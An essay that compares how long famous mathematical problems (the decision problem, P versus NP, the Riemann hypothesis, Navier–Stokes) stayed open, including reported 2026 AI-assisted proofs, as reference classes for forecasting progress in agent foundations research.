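Settling the decision problem took about five years once the tools existed, if the last major idea needed was Gödel's method of coding statements as numbers. But Post had anticipated much of the work in the 1920s without publishing it. This suggests that the definition of computability was within reach before Gödel's theorems, though perhaps a convincing case for it was not.

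Turing's final effort took about a year. He attended Newman's lectures in 1935 and submitted his paper in May 1936, when he was 23. Church's took about four years, counting from his first paper on the substitution system in 1932, and he published his answer a few months before Turing. Gandy remarked that a more conventional researcher would have read the existing literature, including Church's work, before working on the problem (*The Incomputable Alan Turing* (2012)).

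### A decade or fifty years

A supporter of agent foundations could find this history encouraging. In 1928 nobody had an adequate definition of a procedure, and the most influential mathematician in the field expected the wrong answer to the decision problem. By the end of 1936 there were several equivalent definitions and two proofs that the problem is unsolvable. Yet an observer in 1934 could have concluded from years of partial results that the field was stuck on special cases.

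But those eight years of work built on earlier work. Turing's proof used an exact logical language that went back to Frege in 1879, 57 years earlier. It also used an idea Georg Cantor published in 1891, which was to go down a list and take the first digit of the first entry, the second digit of the second, and so on. Hilbert and Ackermann's textbook supplied an exact statement of the problem. Church, Post and Turing reached the definition at nearly the same time, which also suggests long preparation. That timing would be surprising if the definition had depended mainly on one person's unusual insight.

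The second reading is better supported, but its implications for agent foundations depend on how much of the groundwork is already done. Researchers in the field can build on probability theory, game theory and computability, which were well developed by the 1950s. If that is all the groundwork they need, the decision problem is a discouraging comparison, because people with the right groundwork found the definition in about a decade. If a theory of agents needs ideas that nobody has developed yet, the field may be closer to Leibniz's position than to Turing's, and ten years without an answer would not be surprising.

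The answer to the decision problem was also an impossibility proof. Once Turing had defined a machine, he could rule out every procedure by showing that one imagined machine leads to a contradiction. Agent foundations has a similar result in the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for machines that trust their successors, and some people argue that alignment itself may be impossible. But most of the problems in the 2014 agenda require methods that work, such as a way to reason about logical counterfactuals or to design an agent that accepts correction. A good definition would clarify what such a method has to do, but researchers would still have to find the method.

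## P versus NP

Church and Turing showed that no procedure can answer certain questions. P versus NP is about questions that a procedure can answer, and how quickly it can do so. It is the only one of the five cases that is still unsolved.

In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding a clique, a group of Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Suppose someone wants a clique of 20 in a network of 1,000 people. A computer can check any 20 suggested names by looking up 190 pairs. But there are about 3 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 people out of 1,000, and a computer that tested a trillion groups a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. Fortnow writes that nobody knows a significantly faster method.

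P is the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a machine can check a proposed solution that quickly. Every problem in P is also in NP. The open question is whether every problem in NP is also in P, so that the two classes are equal.

### From Gödel's letter to Cook's theorem

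Gödel raised a version of the question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. No procedure can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, but a machine can find out whether it has a proof of at most n symbols by trying every string up to that length. Gödel wanted to know how much faster a machine could be. If it needed only about n or n² steps, he wrote, machines could take over mathematicians' reasoning about yes-or-no questions. According to Aaronson's *My 116-page survey article on P vs. NP*, the mathematician John Nash had come close to asking the same thing in a 1955 letter to the US National Security Agency.

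Stephen Cook gave the question its modern form in 1971, when he proved that satisfiability is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true.

Cook's proof resembles Turing's translation of machines into logic. Every problem in NP has a machine that checks proposed solutions quickly. Cook showed how to write a formula describing each step of that machine's run, with the proposed solution left as unknown variables. The formula can be made true exactly when some solution passes the check. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

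In 1972 Richard Karp extended this to a list of 21 problems, including the clique problem. The formula "(x or y) and (not x or z)" shows how satisfiability translates into the clique problem. Each term in each bracket becomes a person, so the first bracket gives x and y, and the second gives "not x" and z. Two people are friends if their terms come from different brackets and don't contradict each other. Here the only two people from different brackets who aren't friends are x and "not x". For any pair of friends, such as x and z, setting both terms to true makes the formula true. In the same way, a formula with 50 brackets has a solution exactly when its network has a clique of 50.

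Leonid Levin reached similar results independently in the Soviet Union and published them in 1973. Researchers have since linked tens of thousands of problems in this way, so either all have fast methods or none do. P versus NP is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven prize problems. Fortnow wrote on December 3, 2026, that it was still open.

### The three barriers

Most researchers expect that P ≠ NP. A proof would have to rule out every fast algorithm for satisfiability, including those nobody has thought of. Since 1975 researchers have proved three theorems, called barriers, that each show why a whole family of methods can't produce such a proof.

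The obvious method to try was Turing's. His argument, called diagonalization, builds a machine that runs another machine and then does the opposite. It uses only the other machine's output, not the details of how that machine works. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay asked what would happen if every machine could also consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers one type of question in a single step. Turing's kind of argument would still work, because all the machines would share the same oracle. Complexity theorists say that such an argument relativizes.

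Baker, Gill and Solovay then described two oracles. The first is so powerful that machines using it can find solutions as easily as they can check them, so P = NP. The second holds a secret list of strings, and the problem is to determine whether the list contains any string of length n. A machine can check a suggested string with one question, but it may have to ask about all 2ⁿ strings to find one on the list, so P ≠ NP with this oracle. When n is 100, that is about 10³⁰ questions.

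A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also have to hold for machines with the first oracle, where P = NP, so no such proof can exist. The second oracle rules out a relativizing proof that P = NP in the same way. Any solution must therefore use some fact about computation that stops being true when machines have oracles.

Many researchers turned to circuits made of "and", "or" and "not" gates. If a problem has a fast algorithm, it also has a small circuit for each input length, so showing that some problem in NP has no small circuits would prove that P ≠ NP. In the 1980s, researchers proved limits of this kind for restricted circuits. For example, small circuits with a fixed number of layers can't determine whether the number of 1s in the input is odd.

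In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why these methods had not worked for circuits in general. The existing proofs relied on a property that many functions have but no function with a small circuit has. A computer could test for it fairly quickly, given a table of the function's outputs. Razborov and Rudich called such proofs natural.

A property like this would also break codes. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions. These have small circuits, but no fast test should be able to tell them from random functions. A random function would have the property reasonably often and a pseudorandom function never would, so testing for it would distinguish the two. If secure pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that problems in NP lack small circuits. This barrier is weaker than relativization because it depends on an unproved assumption. But the assumption implies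 that P ≠ NP, so most people looking for a proof already believe something close to it.

Around 1990 researchers found a way past relativization by turning logic into arithmetic. They replaced "x and y" with the product xy, and "not x" with 1 − x. These expressions match the logical ones when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values for other numbers, and researchers used those values to prove theorems that relativizing methods can't prove. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this method is not enough to settle P versus NP either. They gave machines access to an arithmetic version of the oracle and found that the known proofs still worked. They also found oracles of this kind for which P = NP and others for which P ≠ NP. They called the new barrier algebrization.

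### Progress without an answer

The barriers are measurable progress on an unsolved problem. Before 1975, a researcher could have spent years looking for a proof by diagonalization alone. Since then, anyone with a proposed proof can check whether it would still work with an oracle, and reject it if so. But the barriers don't show how far away a solution is. Fortnow wrote in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that work on circuits, proof length and algebraic geometry had all stalled well short of the goal, and that the field lacked even a viable approach.

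Agent foundations has a few comparable results, such as the Löbian obstacle and the proof that no method of reasoning can have all the properties Garrabrant and colleagues collected. Both rule out some combinations of properties, but they apply less broadly than the barriers do. The Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, whereas relativization has limited every attempt to resolve P versus NP for 51 years.

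A more basic difference is that everyone agreed on what would count as solving P versus NP, which let Baker, Gill and Solovay prove that a family of methods would fail. Nobody can prove a similar theorem about theories of logical counterfactuals until someone states exactly what such a theory has to do. Aaronson, who taught a course on AI alignment theory in fall 2026, said the field had "no accepted body of mathematical theory". In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) explains that he ran the class like a discussion seminar in the humanities, although its readings included Barasz and colleagues' paper on programs that cooperate. By the standard of the barrier results, agent foundations has made measurable progress on a few exact questions and little on the vaguer ones.

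### What experts expected

William Gasarch, who writes the Computational Complexity blog with Fortnow, has polled researchers on P versus NP three times. In 2002, 61 of 100 respondents expected P ≠ NP and nine expected P = NP, while most of the others had no opinion. The share expecting P ≠ NP rose to 83 percent of about 150 respondents in 2012 and 88 percent of 124 in 2019. Of the 2019 respondents Gasarch counted as experts, 99 percent expected P ≠ NP. People chose whether to answer, so the polls may not represent the whole field.

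In each poll, more than half of the respondents expected an answer before 2100. Nobody can check that prediction yet, but some of the 2002 respondents expected an answer by 2020 and were wrong. Gasarch's own forecasts for the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems for which even approximate solutions are hard to find, suggest how unreliable such dates are. Gasarch (2026) recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that in 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, and OpenAI released a proof that October.

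Experts have also been wrong about which way a question would go. One example is 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, such as −7, 2 and 5. A well-known method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and most researchers believed no method could have an exponent below 2. They believed the same about the exponent 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places on a map. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both beliefs in October 2026, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, with algorithms that have exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. A model at Anthropic had found the first proof.

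The practical gain is tiny. For a million numbers, going from n² to n^1.9992 saves about 1 percent, before counting overhead. But researchers had used the two hypotheses to argue that many other problems have no faster algorithms, and those arguments no longer work.

Three weeks later OpenAI refuted a bolder assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. It states that solving satisfiability for formulas with three terms in each bracket takes at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables and c is some positive constant. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow thought computer scientists were unlikely to disprove assumptions of this kind soon, including a stronger version of this one. The exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows slightly more slowly than n, so the algorithm is still far too slow to show that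 P = NP. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the algorithm gives no new results for some other problems in NP, such as finding the shortest tour of a list of cities.

The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis is a warning about relying on failed searches, but only a modest reason to doubt that P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes that Gasarch wrote roughly two years before the refutations. He believed the 3SUM hypothesis partly because many people had looked for a faster algorithm and failed. He gave the same reason for believing that P ≠ NP, and it now looks weaker. But he found his second reason for P ≠ NP more convincing. By Cook's theorem, a fast algorithm for satisfiability would solve every problem in NP, and he regretted that 3SUM had no theorem like it. Aaronson lowered his confidence that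 P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the exponential time hypothesis was refuted.

### An algebraic counterpart

In 1979 Leslie Valiant proposed an algebraic version of P versus NP that he hoped would be easier. It compares two formulas for a matrix, a square table of numbers. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger matrix, each formula has one product for every way to pick one entry from each row without repeating a column. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the rest. A 20-by-20 matrix has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products.

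The minus signs make the determinant easy to calculate. Subtracting a multiple of one row from another doesn't change it, so a person can turn entries into zeros until only one product is left. For the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 4 − 6, or −2. Subtracting three times the first row from the second gives (1, 2) and (0, −2), whose determinant is also −2. The same subtraction changes the permanent from 10 to −2, so this shortcut doesn't work for the permanent.

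VP is roughly the class of formulas that can be calculated using a number of additions and multiplications that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. It includes the determinant. VNP also allows sums of enormous numbers of terms if each term is easy to calculate, and the permanent is one of the hardest formulas in VNP. Valiant conjectured that the permanent is not in VP, which would imply that VP ≠ VNP.

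On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof found by a Claude model, and OpenAI released its own later that day. Both came with machine-checked proofs in Lean. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows at least as fast as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. This bound equals n raised to a very slowly growing power, so it eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, even n¹⁰⁰. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the exact number needed is still unknown.

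The problem had been open for 47 years. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni had developed a program called Geometric Complexity Theory to solve it with advanced algebraic geometry, as a step toward P versus NP, but neither proof uses their program. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, both proofs finish with a diagonalization, which he called "the oldest trick in the book" and which should let them avoid the natural proofs barrier. This is a caution for agent foundations, because researchers can build a whole program around a problem that someone else then solves by another route.

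VP ≠ VNP does not settle P versus NP. The new result covers only methods that add and multiply, whereas a computer can manipulate the individual digits of its input in any way. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives an example of how different the two settings can be. To test whether an algebraic circuit always outputs zero, a computer can plug in random numbers, because a circuit that isn't always zero will rarely output zero at a random point. The matching question about a circuit of logic gates is as hard as satisfiability.

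### Is a proof close?

The day after the two VP ≠ VNP proofs appeared, OpenAI released another result, showing that the number of steps in the best possible method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n^(9/4). Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that the exponent was 2. Aaronson was more surprised that an AI could prove any lower bound above 2, which he had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) wrote on November 25, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, that for the first time he felt that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

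Fortnow disagrees. On December 3 he wrote that P ≠ NP but that he would not see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He argues that nobody understands computation well enough to rule out every fast algorithm, since an algorithm doesn't have to search for a solution in any recognizable way. In June he had described a made-up method, suggested by Gasarch, that looks for cliques by comparing certain numbers calculated from the whole network. The method doesn't work, but a proof of P ≠ NP would have to rule it out along with infinitely many others. Fortnow compared using AI on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon.

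A commenter on the June post objected that Turing had also ruled out infinitely many algorithms, and with a simple proof. Another replied that Turing's task was easier because he only had to show that no algorithm succeeds, however long it runs. The relativization barrier supports the second commenter, since it shows that Turing's method can't settle P versus NP by itself.

Fortnow's record of predicting AI progress is a reason to discount his forecast. In June he saw "a huge chasm" between the Clay prize problems and the problem AI had just solved, which was about distances between points. By late November AI had solved two of the prize problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted that in 2022 he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years, and said he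 had given up predicting what it would prove next, except on P versus NP. He still thinks that problem needs new techniques that AI won't come up with alone.

Aaronson's evidence gives more reason to doubt Fortnow's confidence than to expect a proof soon. It shows that complexity theorists are poor judges of which problems are nearly as hard as P versus NP. But neither of the new lower bounds applies to general algorithms, and Aaronson does not describe a way to extend them. Fortnow has suggested easier targets, such as proving that no algorithm solves satisfiability in about n² steps. If AI proved that, it would be better evidence that P versus NP is within reach than another algebraic result would be.

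### Counting an unsolved problem

By December 2026, P versus NP had been open for 55 years counting from Cook's paper, or 70 counting from Gödel's letter. These figures are lower bounds on the time it will take to solve the problem. Nobody can calculate the other two measures yet.

P versus NP belongs in the reference class even though it is unsolved, because leaving out unsolved problems makes success look more certain and usually faster than it is. Its 55 years should be recorded as a lower bound, since counting them as a completed time would treat the problem as solved. Statisticians have methods for combining lower bounds with completed times. Agent foundations needs the same treatment, because its 13 years from 2013 to 2026 are also only a lower bound.

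## The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was 112 years old when Cook gave P versus NP its modern form in 1971. Like Fermat's Last Theorem, it is an exact statement, and mathematicians made slow, measurable progress on it for more than a century. In 2026 Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it in about six weeks.

### Zeros and primes

For any number s greater than 1, the zeta function is the infinite sum ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. At s = 2 the sum is about 1.645. In the 1730s Leonhard Euler found that multiplying the factors 1/(1 − 1/pˢ) for every prime p gives the same value, so mathematicians can use facts about the function to learn about the primes.

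In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the real part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also has infinitely many other zeros, all with real parts between 0 and 1. Riemann calculated a few of these and found that their real parts were 1/2. The first is about 0.5 + 14.13i. His hypothesis is that all the zeros in this second group have real part 1/2, which puts them on a vertical line called the critical line. He made a few brief attempts at a proof and then set the question aside, because he didn't need the answer for the rest of his paper.

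The zeros matter because they describe the errors in a simple estimate of how many primes there are. Near a large number x, about one number in ln x (the natural logarithm of x) is prime. Adding up these fractions gives an estimate of 37,607,950,281 primes below a trillion. The true number is 37,607,912,018, so the estimate is too high by 38,263. Riemann found a formula for the error in which each zero contributes a wave, and the wave's height grows roughly like x raised to the zero's real part. When x is a trillion, x^(1/2) is a million but x^(3/4) is a billion, so a single zero with real part 3/4 would allow much larger errors. In 1901 Helge von Koch showed that if the hypothesis is true, the error is never much larger than √x.

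Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin had already used part of this connection in 1896. They independently proved that the estimate's percentage error becomes arbitrarily small as x grows, by showing that no zero has a real part of exactly 1. Mathematicians later proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis or its generalized version, which covers related functions used to count primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. In 1997, for example, four mathematicians used the generalized version to prove that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. A proof of either version would establish the theorems that still depended on it.

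### The human record

Mathematicians could not show that all the zeros were on the critical line, so they tried to show that many of them were.

| Year | Mathematicians | Share of zeros proved to be on the line |
|---|---|---|
| 1914 | G. H. Hardy | Infinitely many, but possibly 0 percent |
| 1942 | Atle Selberg | Some fixed share above 0 percent |
| 1974 | Norman Levinson | More than 1/3 |
| 1989 | Brian Conrey | More than 2/5 |
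| 2020 | Kyle Pratt and three colleagues | More than 5/12, or at least 41.6 percent |

Hardy's result allowed for 0 percent because an infinite collection can be a vanishing share of a larger one. For example, there are infinitely many square numbers, but they make up only 0.1 percent of the numbers up to a million, and their share falls toward zero as the range grows.

The bound rose by less than two percentage points between 1989 and 2020. At that pace it would have taken more than a thousand years to reach 100 percent. Even reaching 100 percent would not have proved the hypothesis, since exceptions could still exist that were too rare to affect the percentage. Computers had also checked more than 12 trillion zeros and found them all on the line, but they could not check all of the infinitely many zeros.

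Howlett wrote in *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* (May 2026) that hardly anyone was trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis. People were therefore still doing less direct work on it than its age suggests.

### August and October 2026

The next improvement came from Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician. He asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself while he mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Two of the copies developed the main ideas and 13 contributed to them, while 30 tried to find new ideas and failed. Most of the rest checked the work.

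Claude raised the bound from 41.6 to 67.2 percent, without proving the hypothesis, by combining a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri with recent work by four other mathematicians. The zeros on the line contribute positively to a certain algebraic expression, and the zeros off it contribute negatively. Claude used two totals to show that the positive part must be large. In a simple version of this reasoning, if the numbers in a list add up to 10 and their squares add up to 20, at least five of them must be positive.

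The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman studied the proof, and two outside experts examined it, including Conrey, who had set the 1989 record. Anthropic did not expect the technique to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* went further, calling the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Both were right about the technique, since the final proof took a different route, but that proof came only about three months later.

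On October 6 OpenAI released two proofs of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, among hundreds of other results. Under this hypothesis, all the zeros have real parts below some fixed number less than 1. Until then, nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought such a result was "complete science fiction". According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts worked through the argument within two weeks, and one called its implications "staggering".

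### Alpöge and Claude's proof

Alpöge's timeline starts with another OpenAI result from October 6, on what he calls the Stepanov determinant, and ends on November 16 with a proof of the generalized hypothesis. He announced the proof four days later. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of his note.

The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 for an easier relative of the hypothesis, which André Weil had proved around 1940. The easier version limits how many solutions an equation can have when numbers wrap around at a prime, like the hours on a clock. Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero several times at every solution, as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there are at most ten solutions.

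Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, but whole numbers have no ordinary derivative. Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, which turn one modular form into another. Claude suggested that for primes up to X the chain should have about √X links. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

The rest of the argument finds an upper and a lower limit for a kind of volume. The upper limit becomes smaller the more the number of primes differs from the expected number. The lower limit holds for much the same reason that a nonzero whole number is at least 1 away from 0. The largest terms in the two limits cancel, which leaves a limit on how large the difference can be. Longer chains improve this limit but also introduce larger errors. The two effects balance at about √X links, where the limit is close to √X, as the hypothesis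 requires.

By Alpöge's account, he chose the strategy. He had found a simplified setting where two quite different ideas could be combined, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the real problem. He wrote that after that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and admitted he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics surrounding the argument. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* contrasts his repeated exchanges with Claude with OpenAI's October results, almost all of which came from a simple prompt.

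It is hard to tell how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. Sumner's attempt in August had almost no mathematical guidance and fell well short, but Claude may have improved in the three months between the two attempts. OpenAI's model also proved the weaker hypothesis with little or no help. Nobody has reported a fair test, which would give the same model the same amount of computing without Alpöge's guidance.

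Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the proof used, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. The total was almost certainly far more than August's 31 million tokens, because the final code alone has 17 million lines.

### Checking and understanding the proof

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) notes that people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and that almost all are wrong. Alpöge released no ordinary paper for mathematicians to referee, but his proof was in Lean, so the experts involved could know whether it was correct without understanding the argument.

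*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four things to confirm. The first was that Lean's version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. That version was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it before anyone had a proof. Second, dozens of people confirmed that the code compiled. Third, two independent tools compared the theorem it proves with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. Finally, several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

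Much of the checking took less than a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by the evening of the announcement, and that one independent checker took less than 28 minutes. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

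Understanding the proof is taking longer. Alpöge first said that a written version came to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, he later called that figure a joke and admitted that much of the length was probably unnecessary. The article puts the real length at 60,000 pages. On November 25 Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude released a version with about 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein had by then drafted a 265-page guide for human readers, but it still relies on 13 statements it does not prove. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true".

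### New concepts or old ones

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prized problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were "pretty sure" that solving one would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Williams). So far, specialists see much more evidence of a new connection than of a new type of mathematics.

The number theorist Filippo Nuccio wrote that the proof "basically contains all number theory produced in the last 50 years", as Quanta Magazine reported. Tao's preliminary view was similar, that it used the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and of the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems linking number theory with modular forms and related objects. But Alpöge describes one of the two ideas in his simplified setting as new and shocking, so the proof did more than assemble existing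 theorems.

A rough measurement supports this. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, used Claude to sort the steps of five machine-checked proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 29 percent of the cases where one step used another, the two steps came from different fields. Zador, who is not a mathematician, sorted the steps automatically from the names of files and results, so the exact figures don't mean much. He compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search that the computer Deep Blue used to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. That comparison leaves out Alpöge's choice of strategy, which ruled out most of the possible arguments before the final stage.

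If this early picture holds, the proof is better evidence that AI can combine a very large body of existing theory than that it can create missing theory. Mathematicians may revise the picture as they simplify the argument and learn which parts it needed.

### The Navier–Stokes problem

In September 2026, before the Riemann proof, OpenAI solved another of the Clay prize problems, this one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water move. The problem asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions must always keep doing so under these equations. OpenAI proved that it need not, using an example in which an outside force pushes the fluid and the fluid's speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The official problem allows an outside force as long as it is smooth. Real fluids can't reach infinite speed, so the equations must stop describing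 them accurately before that point.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, were working on a rival proof. By Buckmaster's account, Alpöge had received tips that someone had told OpenAI about their progress, and Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at the company on September 3. These tips do not establish that OpenAI used their ideas. According to Williams, OpenAI also drew criticism for allegedly bullying the two men.

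On November 20, the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which the breakdown happens with no outside force. The priority dispute therefore concerns the prize problem as Clay stated it, and the pair have their own claim to the unforced version. The dispute also shows why the date of a solution is becoming a less reliable sign of how hard the problem was. When several groups with similar models choose the same famous problems, the date depends partly on when they started and how much computing they bought.

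### How long it took

The Riemann hypothesis took 167 years from Riemann's paper to Alpöge's announcement. The Navier–Stokes problem took 26 years from the Clay Mathematics Institute's statement of it, or 92 from Jean Leray's 1934 work, which proved that weaker solutions exist but left open whether they stay smooth.

Nobody can yet say how long the tools for the Riemann proof had existed. If the OpenAI result at the start of Alpöge's timeline was the last major idea the proof needed, the full set of tools had existed for 41 days. If that result only pointed Alpöge toward methods already in the literature, the tools may have been available for years or even decades. The shorter versions of the proof should help settle this, because they will show which theorems the proof requires.

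The final effort took 41 days, compared with about eight years for Wiles. But Alpöge had been fascinated by the hypothesis all his life and had spent months working with Claude on other mathematics. A company can also run many copies of a model at once, which together can do far more work in 41 days than one person could.

Alessandro Maria Masullo had been developing a different proof without AI for more than a decade. Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced Masullo's 940-page draft hours after Alpöge's note appeared. Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems. If mathematicians can repair it, people were closer to a proof than almost anyone thought, and AI deserves less of the credit for the timing.

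### What a problem's age now predicts

Forecasters expected the hypothesis to stay open much longer. In October Tao thought that AI could not yet make headway on it, and suggested that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. A week before the announcement, users of the forecasting site Metaculus still predicted 2035, though Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't keep their predictions up to date. Forecasters with strong track records had put the chance of another Clay prize problem being solved by the end of the year at only 10 percent.

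For an exact statement whose proof can be checked, the number of years it has been open no longer predicts how much longer it will stay open. A long record of failure used to be good evidence that a problem would last, because the next attempt would probably come from similar people using similar methods. AI models can now search much more of the literature and try far more ideas than those people could. Between September and November 2026, they helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem after 26 years, VP versus VNP after 47 and the Riemann hypothesis after 167. P versus NP was still open after 55 years.

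Not every such problem will necessarily be solved soon. People hear about the successes, and the companies choose which problems to attempt and which results to release. Henry Wilton, another of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts, complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how it selected its problems or how often its attempts failed. Without that information, nobody can use the successes of 2026 to reliably forecast progress on a particular problem.

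## How long open problems last

The four solved problems took from eight years to more than three centuries, a range too wide to give a forecast. All five problems were also chosen partly because they are famous. Larger samples can provide a solution rate, the chance per year that an open problem is solved, and a half-life, the time it takes for half the problems in a set to be solved.

In 2014 AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, looked up conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was posed and resolved. It updated the list in 2020. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) uses this list to estimate a half-life of 117 years for conjectures.

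### Counting problems that are still open

Bergal used the Kaplan–Meier method to include the conjectures that were still open. Medical researchers use this method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

In an invented example with five conjectures, mathematicians solved three, after 10, 40 and 60 years. The other two are still open after 20 and 100 years.

1. All five conjectures reached year 10, when mathematicians solved one. The share still open falls to 4/5, or 80 percent.
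2. One conjecture is only 20 years old. It leaves the calculation at year 20, because nobody knows how much longer it will last. The share stays at 80 percent.
3. Three conjectures reached year 40, when mathematicians solved one. The share falls to two thirds of 80 percent, or 53 percent.
4. Two conjectures reached year 60, when mathematicians solved one. The share falls to half of 53 percent, or 27 percent.

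The share first drops below half at year 60, so the estimated half-life is 60 years. Ignoring the open conjectures would give 40 years, the median of 10, 40 and 60. Treating them as if they had been solved today would also give 40.

Bergal then fitted a curve in which the share of problems still open falls by the same percentage every year, about 0.6 percent, which gives a half-life of 117 years. The fit was close, but it left out the final point, at 750 years, because the estimated share there was zero and the spreadsheet function could not handle a zero.

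### A second estimate

The other study of this kind started from a forecast about P versus NP. In December 2010, Arbesman and Courtland estimated in New Scientist that the problem had about a 50 percent chance of being solved by 2024, based on how long 18 solved problems had taken. A reader objected that the sample left out unsolved problems. Lists of only solved problems are common, but nobody can work out a half-life from them. For example, *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures proved since 1960, including the Heawood conjecture, which took 78 years, and the Adams conjecture, which took eight.

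Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, found dates for 144 conjectures on Wikipedia, of which 60 were solved and 84 were open. They estimated a solution rate of 1 percent a year, which gives an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69 years. The average is longer because a few conjectures last a very long time.

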